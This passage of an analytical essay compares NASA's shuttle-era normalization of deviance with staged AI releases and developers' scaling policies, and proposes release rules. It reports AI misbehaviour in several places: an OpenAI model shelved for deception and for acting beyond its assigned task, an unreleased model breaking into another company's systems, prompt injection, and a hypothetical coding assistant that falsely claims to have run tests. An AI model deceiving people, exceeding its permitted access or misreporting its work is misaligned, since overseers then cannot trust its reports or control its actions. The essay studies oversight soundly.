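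The safe return alone proves almost nothing, because by the formula applied to the shuttle's record, one safe flight puts an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance of a loss. The number of damaged places is much more informative. If the second entry had caused the damage, removing it should have greatly reduced the damage, and it did. Another hundred missing pieces from the shield would have shown that NASA had the cause wrong, even if the crew had landed unharmed.

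NASA's rationale was far better than the one it used for foam in 2002, because engineers had found a cause, reproduced it, changed the conditions and made a prediction that the flight could disprove. Camarda's complaint about the models was still reasonable before launch, because nobody had tested a full-size shield on the new path. An uncrewed flight would have tested the same prediction without risking four lives, although it would have required money and time.

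NASA plans to fly the next crew on Artemis III in 2027 with a heat shield made of a more porous version of Avcoat. The small porous patches that survived Artemis I undamaged are a good reason to expect the new material to work, but NASA has not yet flown a whole shield made of it.

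## What the shuttle record implies for staged AI releases

Developers of the most capable AI systems have adopted something like NASA's reviews. They often release a new model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and finally to the public, with an approval decision before each stage. Staged release lets a developer discover problems while few people are exposed to them. It also produces a series of uneventful steps, and NASA's managers repeatedly used uneventful flights as a reason to approve further flights.

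### How developers decide on a release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later rewrite of the policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Each framework lists capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Staff judge whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves. If it has, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before going further.

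OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

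On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company released GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for three stages: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defenses against misuse after external release.

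Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies on a written argument about risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Specialists draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

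Anthropic requires a Risk Report on every public model at least twice a year. Between reports, it must analyze a new public model separately only if it judges the model significantly more capable than all those it has already analyzed. As with NASA's reviews, a series of small changes could escape notice, though the regular reports limit this problem.

Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 illustrate these stages. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards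 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

During the restricted stage, organizations repaired their software, which made a wider release less dangerous. A shuttle delay had no comparable benefit. But the restricted stage was a poor test of whether safeguards would withstand people trying to misuse the model, because Anthropic had chosen the users. A clean record among selected users, like a record of warm launches, provides little evidence about conditions nobody has tried.

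### The argument that AI developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It argues that four mechanisms preceded these disasters and are now at work in AI.

Staged AI releases face two problems that also affected the shuttle program. The first is production pressure. A few companies are competing with one another, and the United States with China, so safety work can look like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case. The second is false assurance from success. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time.

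Barkett and colleagues take the third, structural secrecy, from Vaughan. Safety staff, product staff and executives work with different information and incentives, so a worrying test result may be documented without affecting the decision. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to constrain them. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

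The point about oversight has the strongest support in the companies' own documents. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives usually make the final decision, under rules that the company can rewrite. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. If Vaughan is right that NASA followed its own rules in handling the O-rings, it would have passed most of such a review in 1984.

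The evidence for structural secrecy is weaker. It comes partly from researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. They had direct knowledge, but colleagues who were satisfied had no reason to resign or speak out.

Barkett and colleagues also rely too heavily on the review of 33 studies by Sedlar and colleagues, which they describe as finding consistent evidence in every industry examined. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed only works about normalization of deviance, so they were likely to find it. All three disasters in the AI paper are also cases where drift ended badly. Barkett and colleagues accept that these cases show how the process works rather than how often it leads to failure.

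In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI system reads and obeys them. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes Rehberger's warning that companies are letting unreliable output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human checks. Rehberger concludes that they are confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

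A clean record is even less reassuring for an AI system than it was for the shuttle, because attackers seek out weaknesses and cold weather does not. Attackers may also ignore a system until it controls something worth stealing, so a year without attacks may only mean that nobody had much reason to try. If Rehberger is right, companies will remove more human checks the longer they go without an attack, which researchers could test.

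### Where the comparison is weak

Barkett and colleagues say they have no proof of drift. If standards were eroding, researchers would resign, companies would revise their policies, and models would misbehave after passing tests. But the same things could happen in organizations learning under difficult conditions. The full record usually becomes available only after a disaster.

AI failures are also harder to measure than O-ring erosion. An inspector could remove an O-ring from a joint and find 0.053 inch of rubber missing, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Even capabilities are hard to measure. Anthropic explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were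 still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such a trial ends. NASA had the same timing problem when it flew eight missions while waiting for a final answer about O-ring erosion.

When measurements are poor, neither a company nor outsiders can easily show whether its standards have slipped.

AI developers are more aware of the danger than NASA was. They employ large safety teams, and some warn the public about the risks of their own products. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not prevent drift if an organization's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's history gives this some support, since a 1999 warning about relying on past success did not stop the agency from doing so in October 2002.

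The shuttle record doesn't show how a developer should respond to competitors. If NASA had waited for a warmer day in January 1986, no rival would have launched a less safe shuttle in its place. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It adds that this has not happened yet. The argument may be correct, but it is convenient for any company that doesn't want to stop.

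The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, while a popular model handles far more tasks than that. If a model completed 3 million tasks without serious harm, the formula applied earlier to the shuttle's record would put the upper bound on the risk at about one in a million per task, which is far better evidence than NASA had. But at that rate, another 3 billion tasks could still cause 3,000 serious harms, and the bound means little if new users behave differently from the old ones.

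A developer can also withdraw a model after release, whereas NASA could not recall Challenger after launch. The developer can therefore reasonably take some risks that would be reckless with a crew on board, if it would notice the harm in time and could undo it.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release, counts against the strongest version of the drift argument. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,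 and accessed apps*). OpenAI therefore gave up a model whose main attraction, its ability to work without human help, was closely related to the fault that led to its cancellation.

Barkett and colleagues claim that people urging caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. That does not seem true of this case, in which poor results on alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) were enough to stop a release.

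The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI's reviews work well in general. The company was still responding to a serious incident from that summer, and NASA was also most careful after accidents. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models the same month, so its customers still had something new. A single refusal also doesn't show how many models with similar faults OpenAI approved. Reviewers would need the same test results for the models that passed to find out.

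Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) notes that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The review worked if that model met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. But if it was approved mainly for being better than GPT-6.1, the rejected model had become the new baseline.

### Do the frameworks follow evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. Developers who are learning should revise their frameworks in response to new safety information and clarify or strengthen their thresholds. Signs of drift would be revisions that follow competitive events, more permissive language, and more entrenched clauses about competitors.

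| Revision | Main change | Reason behind it | Points toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rivals' conduct | Drift |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and added Risk Reports | Ambiguous tests, politics, and safeguards too hard to achieve alone | Both |
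| OpenAI, August 2026 | Required more monitoring and began rewriting its framework | An incident and evidence of a dangerous capability | Learning |

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about rivals. The clause gave the company a reason to lower its requirements that was unrelated to the safety of its own model, although it did not lower any requirement by itself.

Anthropic's revision is harder to classify. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 rewrite no longer promised to keep that commitment regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave one reason based on new safety information, which was that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its other reasons concerned politics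 and the limits of what one company could do.

The rewrite also includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, which fits the prediction for drift. But some are demanding. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. A company that declares a model too dangerous to train without certain protections has a strong reason to build them. That pressure weakens if the company can revise the declaration when the protections prove too hard to build. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It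 still favors honesty about constraints over promises a company will not keep.

OpenAI's changes in August 2026 are the clearest case of rules changing in response to evidence, though, as at NASA, the stricter rules came after a failure. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and early results suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training on the company's latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also required monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in, because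 it had underestimated what the model could do.

The test doesn't cover another reason to revise a rule, that people find it hard to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. The company may well be right that fewer, better evaluations are safer, but NASA also had reasons each time it loosened its standard for turbine blades that kept cracking.

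Researchers cannot tell from dates alone whether a rival's release prompted a revision, because rivals release models so often. If those releases came at random, on average every three weeks, a revision on any given day would have about a 76 percent chance of falling within 30 days after a release. Researchers would have to compare what each revision changed with the safety evidence available at the time.

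### Six rules for a release

The shuttle record suggests six rules for approving a wider release. Barkett and colleagues recommend versions of several of them, including the first and the last. NASA never applied all six together, so the evidence for them comes mainly from what went wrong without them.

| Rule | Shuttle failure behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance only on positive evidence of safety | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail | Delays to models that are safe and useful |
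| Compare with the original threshold, not the last release | The damage on 51-B stretched the "experience base" | Bad thresholds last longer |
| Let acceptances expire | Mulloy cited the 41-C approval a year later | Repeated work and rushed tests |
| Keep unresolved anomalies on the agenda | The STS-107 review did not discuss the foam loss on STS-112 | Long agendas |
| Carry dissent to the final decider | Reinartz did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference | More of senior managers' time |
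| Separate the power to halt from the duty to ship | Managers with a schedule to meet declined to classify foam loss as an anomaly | Too many stops |

OpenAI already applies the first rule to top-priority alerts, expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. Good evidence about rare faults takes many tests to gather. A developer needs about 30,000 tests without a fault to be 95 percent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the tests count only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence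 for closely monitored internal use than for public release.

Comparing a model only with the previous release lets standards slip unnoticed. If each release may be 10 percent worse than the one before, the eighth update could be more than twice as bad as the original. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why reviewers need to keep the old standard in view. In March 2025 the company set one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had done so.

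In the version in force since July 2026, the test is instead whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The change may have reduced protection only slightly, because the earlier, lower threshold had mainly required an analysis of misaligned models, which Anthropic now includes in its Risk Reports. NASA's debris rule, which no mission met, shows that developers do have to correct bad thresholds, but they should still report how a model performs against both the old and new thresholds.

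An expiry date does little if the same person can keep renewing the acceptance, as Mulloy did by repeatedly waiving the O-ring launch constraint. Renewal should require new evidence, and preferably a signature from someone who did not approve the previous acceptance. A period that is too short is also risky, as Anthropic found with its three-month evaluations.

Anthropic requires each Risk Report to discuss changes in safeguards and missed safety goals, but does not require it to carry forward a list of unexplained behaviors. Such a list could leave managers with too little attention for each item, as NASA's Critical Items List did. To reduce that risk, reviewers could rank the items by the worst harm they might do and by whether anyone knows their cause.

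Anthropic has a procedure for dissent that might have helped Thiokol's engineers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive internal criticism of a Risk Report along with the report, and then share it with the board and the trust. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously, but Boisjoly and Thompson were not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Dissenters can still be overruled when a procedure works, as they were before the launch of STS-121.

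The last rule is the furthest from current practice. The executives who approve releases at OpenAI and Anthropic are also responsible for keeping up with competitors. A separate authority would need staff that product managers could not reassign. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

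A separate authority would also need the access to technical details that NASA lacked with Starliner. OpenAI took a step toward this in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models and safeguards. However, examining a model is different from being able to stop its release. Anyone with that power is likely to use it too often if others blame them for disasters but never for delays.

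### One anomaly in three stages

Suppose a developer builds an AI coding assistant that tests programs and reports the results. The developer decides beforehand to accept at most 1 false claim of having run a test per 1,000 tasks. During internal use, staff find 6 such claims in 2,000 tasks, or 3 per 1,000.

| Stage | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The team blames tight time limits and marks the problem "understood" | The assistant misses the limit, so managers accept the fault for 60 days, for internal use only |
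| Selected partners | 4 false reports per 1,000, "in line with internal use" | Partners get a separate log that exposes false reports, and the fault stays on the agenda |
| General release | The summary lists no new problems, and managers approve | An official outside the product team blocks release until engineers find the cause |

Crashes in the assistant's testing tool caused the false reports, not the time limits. The assistant makes a false report in a fifth of the tasks in which the tool crashes. The tool crashed in 1.5 percent of internal tasks and 2 percent of partners' tasks, which produced the rates of 3 and 4 false reports per 1,000 tasks. It crashes in 10 percent of the public's tasks because their computers are less orderly, so the rate rises to 20 per 1,000. If the public gives the assistant 10 million tasks a month, it will make 200,000 false reports a month, five times as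 many as at the partners' rate, and many users won't check them.

Under the rules, the acceptance expires after 60 days. By then, longer time limits have made no difference, so the team cannot renew the acceptance with the old explanation. An engineer has written that crashes might be the cause, and this note goes to the official who can block the general release. The official asks for a test. Engineers crash the tool on purpose, reproduce the false reports and retrain the assistant.

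They then crash the tool in 1,000 more tasks and find three false reports. The 95 percent upper bound on the false-report rate is about 0.8 percent of crashes. At that rate, even if the tool crashes in a tenth of the public's tasks, the assistant will make fewer than 1 false report per 1,000 tasks, which meets the original limit. The developer releases the assistant six weeks late.

Someone had to think of crashing the tool, because the rules could not provide that idea. If nobody had, the release would have stayed blocked until the official gave in or someone found another explanation. If the false reports had been a harmless error in the log, the developer would have spent the same six weeks learning that it could have released the assistant on time.
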